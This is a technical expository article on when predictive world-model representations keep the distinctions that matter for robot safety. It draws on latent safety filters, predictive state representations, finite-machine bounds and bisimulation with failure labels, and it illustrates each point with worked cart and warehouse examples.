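# When predictive state abstractions preserve safety-relevant reachability

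## What does it mean for a representation to preserve reachability?

A state abstraction describes a situation without some of its details. Robots and other learning agents depend on such descriptions because a single camera image can hold tens of thousands of numbers, only a few of which matter for choosing the next action. A predictive state abstraction keeps the details that help forecast what will happen. The idea is old in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, and engineers now use it to build *world models*, learned programs that forecast the consequences of an agent's actions.

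To keep a robot safe, an engineer needs to know about *reachability*, meaning which states the system can still get to from its current state, with what probability and under which actions. Two situations may look alike and develop alike for a long time even though only one of them ends in an accident. A model that treats them as the same situation can forecast nearly everything correctly and still be wrong about the danger. It therefore matters under what conditions a representation trained for prediction also distinguishes situations that differ in danger.

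### States, observations and latent states

The *state* x of a system is everything about the world that affects what can happen next, whether or not anyone observes it. An agent receives an *observation* o, such as a camera frame, and chooses an *action* a. Its *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and a *policy* π is a rule for choosing the next action. For agents that observe only part of the world, *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the state and defines everything on histories, because an agent can use only its history to choose actions. A safety analysis must include the state, because accidents happen to the physical system.

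An *encoder* E maps an observation or a history to a *latent state* z, often a list of a few hundred numbers. A world model consists of an encoder and a learned rule for how z changes under each action. Because z is smaller than the input, the encoder usually *merges* some states, meaning it gives them the same z. A *fiber* is the set of all states that share one latent state. If an encoder keeps a car's position and drops its speed, each fiber contains all the states in which the car is at a given position, whatever its speed.

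Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that any safety check that takes only z and a proposed action as input returns the same decision for every state that the encoder maps to the same z. If the action is harmless in one of those states and disastrous in another, the check is wrong about one of them, and a better classifier on top of z does not help. They also distinguish cases where the sensors return the same observation for both states from cases where the observations differ but the encoder drops the difference. A new encoder can fix only the latter.

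### States that have not failed yet

The *failure set* F contains the states the agent must never enter, such as all positions in which a robot touches an obstacle. An agent can be outside F and still have no way to avoid entering it later. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot arm that yanks up the bottom of an open bag of sweets. For a moment nothing lies on the table, but no later motion of the arm can prevent the spill. Derajić's (2026) dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, makes the same distinction for moving robots. A state is collision-free if the robot touches nothing now, and it is safe only if some sequence of controls keeps the robot collision-free for all future time.

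In the experiments of Nakamura and colleagues, a simulated car drives at a fixed 1 metre per second, turns by at most 1.25 radians per second, and has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car heading straight for the centre of the obstacle must start turning at least about 52 centimetres from the edge. If it gets any closer before turning, it can no longer avoid a collision, even though it has not hit anything yet. A car at the same spot facing the other way is safe, so an encoder that kept position and dropped heading would put a doomed car and a safe one on the same fiber.

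To put a number on this, engineers choose a *margin* l(x), a function that is negative exactly on the failure set. Distance to the nearest obstacle, with a minus sign inside it, is a common choice. The *safety value* of a state is then

V(x) = sup over policies π of the minimum over times t ≥ 0 of l(x_t), with x_0 = x.

V(x) is the worst margin on the trajectory if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on. (The "sup" is the best result that policies can achieve or approach.) If V(x) is negative, the agent can no longer avoid failure. V(x) can never exceed l(x), because the minimum over time includes the present. A doomed state outside the failure set has l(x) ≥ 0 and V(x) < 0.

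Nobody has to search through whole policies to find V. The worst margin on a trajectory is either the margin now or the worst margin on the rest of it, and the action affects only the rest. If f(x, a) is the state that follows x under action a, this gives a recursion:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions a of V(f(x, a)) }.

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AnySafe* that the safety value is the minimum margin along a trajectory, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards. A trajectory with margins 3, 1, −1 and 4 has a total of 7 but a safety value of −1, because the good margin at the end does not undo the crash before it.

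For the many systems with some randomness, a yes-or-no verdict is too crude. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) argue for using the probability of getting through a given number of steps without failure. Its counterpart, the failure probability under the safest policy, also has a recursion. Let p_k(x) be the smallest achievable probability of failing within k steps from state x. It equals 1 inside the failure set. Outside it, p_0(x) = 0 and p_{k+1}(x) is the minimum over actions of the expected value of p_k at the next state. k can grow without limit, but Jang and colleagues warn that the result is often useless for comparing states. If every step carries some unrelated one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident, failure is eventually certain from every state, so all states get the same score.

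### Two carts and a lamp

Suppose two carts roll along a track towards a ledge, one with working brakes and one with failed brakes. In the first video frame, a warning lamp glows on the faulty cart. After that, the lamp is out of view and the carts look identical. While a cart rolls, the agent can only let it coast, so it cannot test the brakes early. Each coasting step brings the ledge into view with probability 0.1. At the ledge the agent can brake, which stops the cart with working brakes, but the other cart falls.

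The safest policy for either cart is to brake at the ledge. With working brakes, the failure probability is 0 over any number of steps. If we count the fall as part of the step that brings the ledge into view, the faulty cart's chance of falling within H coasting steps satisfies p_H = 0.1 + 0.9 p_{H−1} with p_0 = 0, which gives p_H = 1 − 0.9^H. This tends to 1 as H grows, so the faulty cart is certain to fall eventually.

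If a world model's latent state does not encode the lamp, both rolling carts lie in the same fiber. At the ledge, the model's best forecast is the average over the carts in its training data. If a share q of those carts had failed brakes, the model predicts that braking will fail with probability q and outputs q(1 − 0.9^H) for both carts.

| Coasting steps H | True risk, working brakes | True risk, failed brakes | Model without the lamp, q = 1/2 | Model without the lamp, q = 1/100 |
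|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

The model's figures are accurate for the fleet as a whole but wrong for every cart. While a cart is rolling, the model's next-frame forecasts are also perfect, because the ledge appears with probability 0.1 for either cart. The error appears only in forecasts that reach past the ledge, so merging the carts adds very little to the training loss if few training frames come from there. Merging them also doesn't affect the agent's choice of action here, because braking is right for both carts. But it does harm anyone who relies on the risk figure, such as an operator deciding whether to put a passenger on board.

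*What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (2026) offers a criterion for networks that update an internal state with each new input. Under this criterion, a difference between two internal states is safe to remove exactly when no relevant future distinguishes them. The model therefore has to keep track of the lamp, because what happens after braking distinguishes the carts. But this depends on which futures count as relevant. If a designer counts only the next frame, the lamp is expendable until the last moment of the ride.

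### Three strengths of "preserves"

The strictest requirement is that the safety value V be constant on every fiber. V is then a function of z, and the encoder has lost nothing that matters for this failure set. Such an encoder may still discard a lot, including colours, textures and differences in speed that don't affect whether the agent can escape. The requirement is also weaker than *bisimulation*, a relation that requires merged states to match in their labels or rewards and to move, with equal probabilities, to states that match again. An encoder that merges the two carts fails the requirement on V badly. If the margin is +1 for a cart that has not fallen and −1 for one that has, the rolling cart with working brakes has a safety value of +1 and the faulty one −1, though their present margins are equal. Checking only that the *margin* is constant on each fiber would therefore miss the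 problem.

A one-sided condition is often enough for safety: no unsafe state may be encoded as a latent state that the system treats as safe. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent safe set with this property by encoding all unsafe states and keeping only the latent states that none of them map to. One unsafe state therefore rules out every state that shares its encoding. Any encoder can satisfy this condition, even one that maps every state to the same z, as long as the system never treats that z as safe. But with a poor encoder, the system refuses more safe states along with the unsafe ones. Without the lamp, for example, the agent would have to keep both carts off the track.

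An intermediate requirement is that the safety value vary by at most a stated amount on each fiber. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) use a quantity of this kind, the *fiber defect*, in *Latent Safety Filters*. They pick a reference state on each fiber and measure how far true safety can fall below its value there, over the fiber's reachable states. States safer than the reference do not count, since they do no harm.

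Their example has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and an encoder that keeps only x₁. If the safety function is 1 − x₁, the missing coordinate is irrelevant and the defect is zero. If it is 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, for a positive constant ℓ, safety falls without bound as x₂ grows, and no finite allowance covers the loss. If the last term levels off, as in 1 − x₁ − ℓ·tanh(x₂), safety never drops more than ℓ below its value at x₂ = 0. Requiring 1 − x₁ ≥ ℓ then ensures safety for every x₂. A bounded defect therefore still allows a one-sided guarantee, but the stricter requirement leaves less room to manoeuvre. In a random system, the failure probability replaces V, and for the merged carts the gap between the two probabilities grows with the horizon until it reaches its maximum of 1.

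### What the usual training objectives reward

World models differ in their *predictive objective*, the training loss that rewards forecasting. In observation reconstruction, a second network reconstructs the observation from the latent state. In next-token prediction, the objective behind language models, a network learns to assign accurate probabilities to the next item in a sequence. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that this objective alone gives no inherent incentive to compress the history into a compact latent state. In reward prediction, the latent state and an action must together determine the expected reward.

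Next-latent prediction requires a representation to determine the next latent state, so the model doesn't have to produce pixels. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the best-known version, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In JEPA, one network predicts a latent state ẑ, the encoder computes the latent state z from the data, and the loss is the distance d(ẑ, z). As Ni and colleagues observe, an encoder that outputs the same constant for every history satisfies next-latent prediction perfectly, so engineers have to combine next-latent prediction with something else.

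None of these losses contains the failure set or the safety value, so if a model trained on them preserves reachability, it does so as a by-product.

### How a latent safety filter works

Engineers already base safety decisions on such models. A *latent safety filter* checks an agent's actions using only the latent state and overrides those it rates as unsafe. Most later work builds on the design by Nakamura and colleagues.

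They begin with a world model. Its encoder takes the current observation and the latent state the model predicted for this moment, and returns an updated latent state z. Information from earlier frames, such as a warning lamp, can persist this way, but the design doesn't guarantee it. The latent dynamics then map z and an action to the next latent state, or to a distribution over next latent states. Both parts learn from recordings, without access to the true state. For the simulated car, the recordings were 2,000 trajectories of random steering, and each frame consisted of a small image and the car's heading.

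The next component is a failure classifier l(z), which serves as the margin. It is trained on observations labelled "failed" or "not failed", and a latent state counts as a failure when l(z) < 0. People only have to label visible failures, not the doomed states. This is a large practical advantage, because people can recognise a spill much more easily than the moment it became inevitable.

The safety recursion finds the doomed states. In latent space it reads

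V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] },

where z′ is the next latent state according to the model and E is the average over its possible values. Exact solvers work on a grid and, by Derajić's account, typically manage about five or six state variables. The latent state for the car has 544 dimensions. Nakamura and colleagues therefore approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the model. They encode a random observation from the recordings, let the latent dynamics simulate up to 25 steps from there, and improve the estimate of V along the way. These simulated trajectories are the "imagined rollouts" of the literature. The robot does not move and nothing spills.

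For the learning to converge they also add a discount factor γ below 1, which gives less weight to failures further off:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }.

Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe even when the model has all the information it needs. Suppose the faulty cart has margins of +1 and −1 and the latent state keeps the lamp. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives the rolling cart a score of about −0.80, which is correctly negative. With γ = 0.9, the score is about +0.15, so the doomed cart is classified as safe. The sign is correct only if γ is above roughly 0.92.

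At run time the filter lets the task policy act while V(z) is positive. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest safety value at the next step. Agrawal and colleagues describe a variant that applies the test to the latent state the model predicts after the proposed action.

If z omits the lamp, the recursion averages the outcomes of faulty and sound carts. Ignoring the discount, the latent value of a rolling cart is 1 − 2q, where q is again the share of faulty carts in the training data. This is positive whenever fewer than half of those carts were faulty, so the filter would approve the faulty cart as well as the sound one. Nakamura and colleagues mention replacing the average with the worst of several samples to make the filter more cautious. But if one cart in a hundred is faulty and each update draws ten samples, a fall would appear in fewer than one update in ten. A filter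 cautious enough to catch it every time would also refuse the sound carts.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles, with 15 runs for each policy. A policy trained by imitation spilled sweets in about 73% of runs without the filter and about 27% with it. Fifteen runs is a small number, and they limit any assurance to the data behind the world model and the classifier. The task also suits the method, because the camera image shows how the bag hangs and moves before anything falls out. The result is therefore weak evidence about hazards like the failed brakes, whose only warning sign was visible in the first frame and then disappeared.

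## Does perfect prediction force a model to separate states with different futures?

Perfect prediction forces a model to separate states with different futures if the predictions are exact for every action sequence of every length and failure is visible in what the model predicts. The proof is short, but the conditions are strict, and a model can violate any of them while scoring perfectly on its training objective.

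### The theorem

A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations that might come next, written t = a₁o₁a₂o₂…a_k o_k. Its probability p(t | h) is the chance of seeing those observations in that order if the agent takes those actions after history h. For a rolling cart, one test is "coast and see the ledge, then brake and see the cart fall". If the warning lamp glowed in the first frame, this test has probability 0.1, because the ledge appears with probability 0.1 and the brakes then always fail. If the lamp was dark, the probability is 0.

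Suppose there are finitely many actions and observations, and two histories h and h′ have the same latent state z. Assume also that:

- the model's prediction from z equals the true probability of every test, whatever its actions and length;
- the actions and observations up to any step show whether failure has occurred by then;
- the policy π chooses each action, possibly at random, from what the agent has done and seen since h or h′.

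Then π has the same probability of failing from h as from h′, within any number of steps and in the long run.

To prove this, note that the model computes its predictions from z alone, so it gives h and h′ the same number for every test. That number is correct for both histories, so p(t | h) = p(t | h′) for all t. Now consider the probability that the future t actually happens when the agent follows π from h. By the chain rule it is a product of alternating factors: the chance that π picks a₁, the chance that o₁ follows, the chance that π then picks a₂, and so on. If π(t) is the product of the policy's factors, the remaining factors multiply to p(t | h):

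P(t happens under π | h) = π(t) · p(t | h).

Let F_k be the set of futures of length k in which failure has occurred by step k. Then

P(failure within k steps under π | h) = sum over t in F_k of π(t) · p(t | h).

Replacing h by h′ changes neither factor, so the sum stays the same. The sum never decreases as k grows, and its limit is the probability of ever failing, so that probability is also the same for h and h′.

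The result also covers agents that remember what happened before h. Once h is fixed, such an agent follows some rule for responding to later observations, and the same rule would do equally well after h′. The lowest achievable risk is therefore the same for both histories. Similarly, if the observations determine the margin l at every step, the worst margin along the trajectory has the same distribution from h as from h′.

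For the carts, the argument is more useful in reverse, going from different risks to a prediction error. If the agent brakes at the ledge, the risk over H coasting steps is 0 after a dark lamp and 1 − 0.9^H after a lit one. A model that merges these histories must therefore mispredict some test. It mispredicts the test above, since one prediction cannot equal both 0.1 and 0.

The theorem is about histories, not physical states. If the lamp is broken, a sound cart and a faulty one can produce the same history, and then even a perfect predictor makes the same predictions for both.

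### Finitely many tests are enough

In a finite system, the probabilities of a small number of tests determine the probabilities of the infinitely many others. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) uses this fact to define state. Its *predictive state representation* (PSR) describes the agent's situation by listing the probabilities of such a set of tests. Each entry is a forecast that an experimenter could check, and none refers to hidden variables.

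The example has five positions in a row. A "float" action moves the system one place left or right at random, and a "reset" action sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 if the agent resets when the system is already at that end, and 0 otherwise. A reset straight after another reset always gives a 1. After one or two floats, the probability that a reset gives a 1 is 0.5. After three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. No fixed number of recent steps is enough to calculate this probability, because a run of floats does not show how many floats came before it. Two test probabilities are enough: the chance of a 1 from resetting now, and the chance of a 1 from floating once and then resetting.

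The general argument uses linear algebra. Suppose the system has n hidden states. Each test then has a list of n probabilities, one for each hidden state the system might start from. After any history, the test's probability is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each hidden state is given that history. At most n such lists can be linearly independent, so we can choose at most n *core tests* such that every other test's list is a weighted sum of theirs. The same weights give that test's probability from the core tests' probabilities after every history. Two histories that give the core tests the same probabilities therefore give every test the same probability. Littman and colleagues find core tests with a search that extends tests one action and observation at a time and never needs a test longer than n steps.

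When the agent knows that the cart is rolling, it can compute every forecast from the probability of one test, "coast, ledge, brake, fall". That probability is 0.1 times the chance that the brakes have failed, which determines every other forecast.

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) arranges all these probabilities in an infinite table with a row for each history and a column for each test. Two histories have the same future exactly when their rows are equal. The number of core tests is the rank of the table, meaning the number of linearly independent columns. The rank can't exceed the number of hidden states, but it can be finite even when no model with finitely many hidden states reproduces the system. Singh and colleagues mention an example with rank 3. After action a and observation o, they update the probability of each core test q to p(aoq | h) / p(ao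 | h), where the old core probabilities determine both the numerator and the denominator.

### How long a test has to be

If two states of a deterministic n-state machine produce different outputs on some input sequence, they also do so on some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs. Ginsburg's *On the Length of the Smallest Uniform Experiment* traces this bound to a theorem that Edward Moore published in 1956, and Saranakomana's *Experiments with Finite State Machines* (1975) gives a full proof.

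Two states belong to the same group if no sequence of k or fewer inputs tells them apart. Raising k can split groups but never join them. If going from k to k + 1 splits no group, no later increase will either. Suppose it took k + 2 inputs to tell two states apart. The first input would lead to a pair of states that k + 1 inputs can tell apart. Since no group split between k and k + 1, k inputs would also be enough for that pair, so k + 1 inputs would be enough for the original two, a contradiction. Each increase in k therefore adds at least one group until the splitting stops permanently. One input already gives at least two groups unless all states behave alike, and n states form at most n groups, so the splitting ends by k = n − 1.

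Saranakomana works through a machine with nine states. One input splits the states into two groups, two inputs into three, three into four, and four into five. Longer sequences split them no further, so four inputs are enough, though the bound allows eight. Some machines need as many inputs as the bound allows. On a track of n cells where every move is one cell forward and a bell rings only in the last cell, the two cells furthest from the bell behave identically until a cart starting from the nearer one reaches it.

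*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) restates the bound for automata whose states are labeled "accepting" or "rejecting". Here n − 2 inputs are enough, because the labels already split the states into two groups before any input. With the labels "failed" and "not failed", the bound applies to reachability. If some plan leads to failure from exactly one of two states, then some plan with at most n − 2 actions does too. The bound also applies to two automata treated as one. If some input sequence leads a model with m states and a system with n states to different labels, then some sequence of at most m + n − 2 inputs does too.

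When there are finitely many states, these results reduce exact prediction to a finite number of checks, but that number can be too large to run. With two actions and 30 states, there are more than 500 million sequences of 29 actions. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so there is no finite n. Researchers who use the related Myhill–Nerode theorem to test trained sequence models therefore check only a sample of possible continuations.

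### When exact one-step prediction is enough

Many training losses compare only the next observation with the forecast. Exact one-step prediction extends to all lengths if the latent state is *updatable*, meaning that the old latent state, the action and the new observation determine the new latent state. Write g(o | z, a) for the predicted probability of the next observation and U for the update rule. If the current latent state is z₀ and z_i = U(z_{i−1}, a_i, o_i), then

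p(t | h) = g(o₁ | z₀, a₁) · g(o₂ | z₁, a₂) · … · g(o_k | z_{k−1}, a_k).

If one-step prediction is exact after every history that can occur, then every factor is exact. Two histories that start with the same z₀ go through the same latent states on any given test, so the whole product is the same for both.

Teoh and colleagues prove a version of this for transformers, the networks behind language models, with tokens in place of actions and observations. If the network's internal state gives the exact distribution of the next token, and that state and the next token together determine the next internal state, then the internal state contains everything in the history that helps predict the rest of the sequence. Training the update rule one step ahead is enough in principle, and Teoh and colleagues train it over several steps only because this gives a richer learning signal. Without the update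 condition, the guarantee fails because a transformer can look up earlier tokens again at any later step.

In the cart example, suppose an encoder has access to all past frames. While a cart rolls, it outputs "rolling", whatever the lamp did. When the ledge appears, it goes back to the first frame and outputs "ledge, sound brakes" or "ledge, failed brakes". Its one-step forecasts are always exact, and its one-step training loss is as low as any model's can be. Yet the cart with sound brakes and the cart with failed brakes share a latent state while they roll. No update rule can fix this, because "rolling" followed by "coast" and a view of the ledge would have to lead to two different latent states. A monitor that reads the latent state while the cart rolls will miss the failed brakes.

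The filter that Nakamura and colleagues designed avoids this problem. Its encoder cannot access earlier frames, so it must retain information about the lamp throughout the ride to make exact forecasts at the ledge.

Checking more than one step ahead does not replace the update condition. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (Wang and Dai, 2026) gives a counterexample for every fixed horizon k, using a process without actions. The process shows the result of a coin toss, then the results of k unrelated tosses, then the first result again. Right after the first toss, the next k observations do not depend on it, so a state built to forecast only those k steps need not store it. One step later, the forecast must include the repeated result, which the state cannot predict if it did not store the first toss. This is consistent with Moore's bound, because a machine that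 remembers a toss for k steps needs more states as k grows. Wang and Dai prove that a state built to forecast the entire future is updatable and can be computed from any other state that predicts the entire future equally well.

### When the observations do not show the failure

If the cart's camera cuts out at the ledge, the last frame is black whether the cart stops or falls. Every test then has the same probability after a lit lamp as after a dark one. A model can merge the two histories and still predict every frame as well as possible. A model that keeps only what it needs to predict frames will merge them, even though the risk of falling differs between them as much as before.

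Littman and colleagues were concerned with prediction, not control, and left rewards out of their definition. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) examines the consequences. In the extreme case where only one observation is possible, every test has probability 1 and the PSR never changes, even though the reward may depend on a changing hidden state. More generally, a PSR with linear rewards can represent a task exactly only if, for each action, the list of rewards across hidden states is a weighted sum of the core tests' lists of probabilities across those states.

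Baisero and Amato analyse a task set in a corridor of five cells. The agent earns one reward for picking up a load at one end and another for dropping it at the other end. It can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. Since the load never affects an observation, the PSR merges "loaded" with "empty" in each cell, and five core tests cover ten states. The closest linear approximation to the rewards gives half a point at either end, whether or not the agent is carrying a load. The best policy for these approximate rewards is to walk to one end and stay there. In simulations of the real task, this policy earned 0.6 on average, compared with 4.5 for the best policy under the true rewards and 1.2 for random actions.

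Of 63 standard benchmark problems, 8 had rewards that an exact predictive state representation (PSR) could not represent. In each of the 8, the largest reward error was at least half the size of the largest reward. Baisero and Amato could solve 6 of the 8 in reasonable time, and in 5 of those the policy based on the approximate rewards did worse than the best policy. The problems are small and handwritten, so the share does not carry over to robots with cameras. But the results show that a model can predict observations exactly and still fail to represent a task's rewards, even in problems that nobody designed to expose this flaw.

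The same work solves this by letting a test end in a reward as well as in an observation. With this change, the model represented the rewards of all 63 problems exactly, and in the 6 solvable ones it led to policies as good as the best. The equivalent for safety is to predict a failure label along with the observations. If failed systems keep the label "failed", the proof above still works. We replace p(t | h) with the probability of seeing t and having failed by its end, and sum over all t of length k. Only the people who train the model need the label, so the agent can act without seeing it.

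### When the training data leave out an action

Suppose all the training data come from a policy that never brakes. Every cart that reaches the ledge falls, whether or not its brakes work. A cart with working brakes and one with faulty brakes therefore have the same future probabilities in the data, so a model can merge the two states and still match the data perfectly. Once the agent starts to brake, only the cart with working brakes has a risk of 0.

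Data from a training policy β determine the products β(t) · p(t | h) in the proof. Dividing by β(t) recovers p(t | h), but only if β(t) is above zero. β(t) is zero for every test that includes braking, so the data provide no information about those tests. If the training policy tried every available action with positive probability after every history, p(t | h) could be recovered for those tests too.

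An error in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose a human operator lifts every cart off the track as soon as the ledge comes into view. No cart in the data falls, so a model can match the data perfectly while predicting no falls at all. Or suppose the operator watches the lamp, brakes only the sound carts and lifts off the rest. Braking then always succeeds in the data, so a model whose latent state omits the lamp will predict that braking always works, even for faulty carts. Here the operator's choices depend on information the model lacks, so the success rate in the data is not the rate the agent would get by braking.

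### When a model predicts only its own latent states

A JEPA's forecasts can be exact even when its latent states omit safety-relevant differences. For example, an encoder might have three outputs, "rolling", "at the ledge" and "finished", where "finished" covers both a stopped cart and a fallen one. Coasting leads from "rolling" to "at the ledge" with probability 0.1, and braking leads from there to "finished" with certainty. These forecasts are exact for action sequences of every length. The latent state is updatable and the encoder is not constant, but the latent state contains no information about the brakes and does not distinguish a fall from a stop.

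*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) proves a theorem about when such latent states are enough for control. A VJEPA, or variational JEPA, predicts a probability distribution over later latent states instead of a single one. The paper first assumes that, for every sequence of H actions, the distribution of the next H latent states depends on the history only through the current latent state. It also assumes that the cost of each step can be computed from the latent trajectory. A lemma shows that the distribution of the total cost then also depends on the history only through the current latent state, and the theorem concludes that some optimal policy needs only the latent state. This applies to safety if the cost is 1 at the moment of failure and 0 otherwise, because the total cost over H steps then equals 1 exactly when failure occurs within H steps.

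The theorem depends on the assumption that the cost can be computed from the latent trajectory. The encoder with three outputs satisfies the condition on prediction perfectly, but a stop and a fall produce the same latent trajectory, so the assumption about cost fails and the lemma does not apply. The theorem therefore shows only that if the latent states already reveal each failure when it happens, accurate prediction ensures that earlier latent states contain that information too.

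Huang's step from total cost to optimal policies also has a gap. The theorem uses an intermediate definition that concerns only the distribution of cost under action sequences chosen in advance. Suppose the track forks and one of the two branches, with equal probability, ends at a ledge. On some tracks, a signal before the fork shows which branch is safe. Any plan chosen in advance fails with probability 1/2, with or without a signal, but an agent that waits for the signal never fails. If the agent can also leave the track now at a risk of 1/4, it should do so only where there is no signal. An encoder that merges the two kinds of track satisfies the definition, yet no single choice is optimal for both. Huang's original condition on latent trajectories closes this gap if it holds at every step. The latent states then form a process whose next state depends only on the present state and action,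 so ordinary planning methods apply.

Huang states that training alone does not guarantee sufficiency. The argument that it can succeed depends on a true predictive state existing, networks flexible enough to represent it, and training that comes close to the best possible solution over many horizons. But a flexible network can also represent the encoder with three outputs, whose latent forecasts are exact, so ruling out that encoder requires something other than latent forecast accuracy, such as a loss on observations or failure labels.

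### Preserving reachability takes less than full prediction

The theorem does not hold in reverse. Suppose each cart has a radio that plays one of a thousand songs. To predict the sound exactly, a model must keep a thousand histories apart, because each song continues differently. The songs do not affect the lowest achievable risk. An encoder that keeps only the lamp and whether the cart is rolling, at the ledge, stopped or fallen gives this risk exactly, though it predicts almost nothing that a microphone or camera records. Wang and Dai argue more generally that a coarser state may be enough if the user needs only a particular decision and not the full distribution of what comes next.

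If a policy brakes only when it hears one particular song, its risk differs after different songs, and a smaller latent state that merges the songs cannot represent this difference. The theorem's conclusion covers every policy that acts on later observations, which is more than most safety decisions require.

An encoder that outputs only the safety value V(x) preserves reachability in the strictest sense, since V is constant on every fiber, but it can discard information needed to choose a safe action. For example, a car with an obstacle slightly to the left of its path has the same V as its mirror image, with the obstacle slightly to the right. The two states therefore share a latent state, although the car must steer right in one and left in the other. For a filter to choose a safe action, the latent state must also determine the safety value that follows each action. That is enough if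 the filter encodes the full state afresh at every step, but if it plans inside the model, the latent state must also determine how the latent state itself will change.

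## Which ways of merging states keep safety properties intact?

Researchers have studied many merging rules that fall between a latent state that predicts every observation and one that contains only the safety value. Merging preserves failure probabilities if the merged states match on failure, both now and after every action. Matching on rewards alone is usually not enough to preserve them.

### Merging rules from fine to coarse

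One encoder is *finer* than another if the second merges every pair of states that the first merges. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006), Li, Walsh and Littman sorted earlier merging rules into five types. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a system in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward.) The finest type is bisimulation, which *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also lists as "model-irrelevance". The other four compare *action values*. An action's value is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy.

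Ni and colleagues extend part of this order from states to histories and add a finer level at the top. An encoder at that level is updatable and predicts the next observation and the expected reward. They prove that every such encoder meets the conditions for bisimulation and that every bisimulation encoder preserves the action values of the best policy, though neither implication holds in reverse.

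| What merged states must share | Do failure probabilities survive? |
|---|---|
| Predictions of all observations and rewards | Yes, if observations reveal failure |
| Rewards and transition probabilities between latent states (bisimulation) | Yes, if merged states must also share the label "failed" |
| Action values under every policy | Only if the reward measures failure and nothing else |
| Action values under the best policy | Only the lowest achievable risk, and only with such a reward |
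| Best action and its value | Only the lowest achievable risk, and only with such a reward |
| Best action | No |

If the reward is −1 on entering the failure set and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected total reward is minus the probability of failure. Even with this reward, the rule in the last row merges the two carts at the ledge, because braking is the best action for both, although their risks of failure differ.

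Walsh, Li and Littman show in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* how much the coarser rules discard. In their grid world, a state consists of two coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. An encoder needs the colour, X and Y to preserve the best policy's action values, X and Y to preserve the best action and its value, and only X to preserve the best action alone. All three rules drop the counter, which has no effect on rewards. If the counter recorded how often a motor had overheated, and the motor caught fire at the limit, all three rules would still drop it as long as the fire didn't change any rewards. Under the coarsest rule, planning in the merged model can also produce a suboptimal policy.

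### Bisimulation with a failure label

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, give a definition that leaves open what has to match. A bisimulation divides the states into classes. For any two states x and y in the same class, every action a and every class C,

P(C | x, a) = P(C | y, a),

where P(C | x, a) is the probability that the next state lies in C. The two states must also have the same labels, the same expected reward for each action, or both, depending on the designer's choice.

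If "failed" is among the labels, the lowest achievable probability of failing within k steps, p_k, is the same for all states in a class. The proof goes step by step. p_0 depends only on whether a state has failed, and states in the same class share that label. Now suppose that p_k has a single value p_k(C) on each class C. For a state x that has not failed,

p_{k+1}(x) = min over actions a of the sum over classes C of P(C | x, a) · p_k(C).

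Every term on the right is the same for all members of x's class, so p_{k+1} is too. The result therefore holds for every k and in the limit. The same argument applies if we replace the minimum with the choices of a policy that acts on classes, so that policy's risk is also constant on each class. To preserve the safety value V, merged states must share the margin l, not just the label.

Delgrange and colleagues also cover properties such as reaching a charging station without first entering a failure state. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) points out that model checking, the automated verification of such properties, mostly reduces to reachability. A verifier can therefore check most of these properties using a bisimulation that respects the right labels.

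### Equal rewards and unequal danger

Suppose a warehouse robot delivers parcels through a clear aisle A or a crowded aisle B. It earns a reward of 1 for driving fast and 0.5 for driving slowly, whether or not it hits a worker. Every trip ends with the parcel delivered, in state H if the robot hit a worker and in state D if it didn't. The robot then stays in that state and earns nothing more.

| State | Reward, fast | Reward, slow | Chance of reaching H, fast | Chance of reaching H, slow |
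|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear aisle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B, crowded aisle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| D, delivered safely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H, hit a worker | 0 | 0 | already there | already there |

A bisimulation that compares only rewards can put D and H in one class, because both give zero reward and never change. A and B then give the same reward for each action and lead to that class with certainty, so they can share a class too. The resulting model has two latent states and predicts every future reward exactly. Its best policy is to drive fast in both aisles, although a collision is 30 times as likely in B. The model has no separate latent state for a collision, so it cannot represent the risk. If fast trips are split equally between the aisles, a collision predictor trained on these latent states can do no better than output 0.155 for both.

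The failure label forces D and H into different classes. A and B then reach H with different probabilities, so they must be in different classes too. The model now has four latent states and gives every risk exactly.

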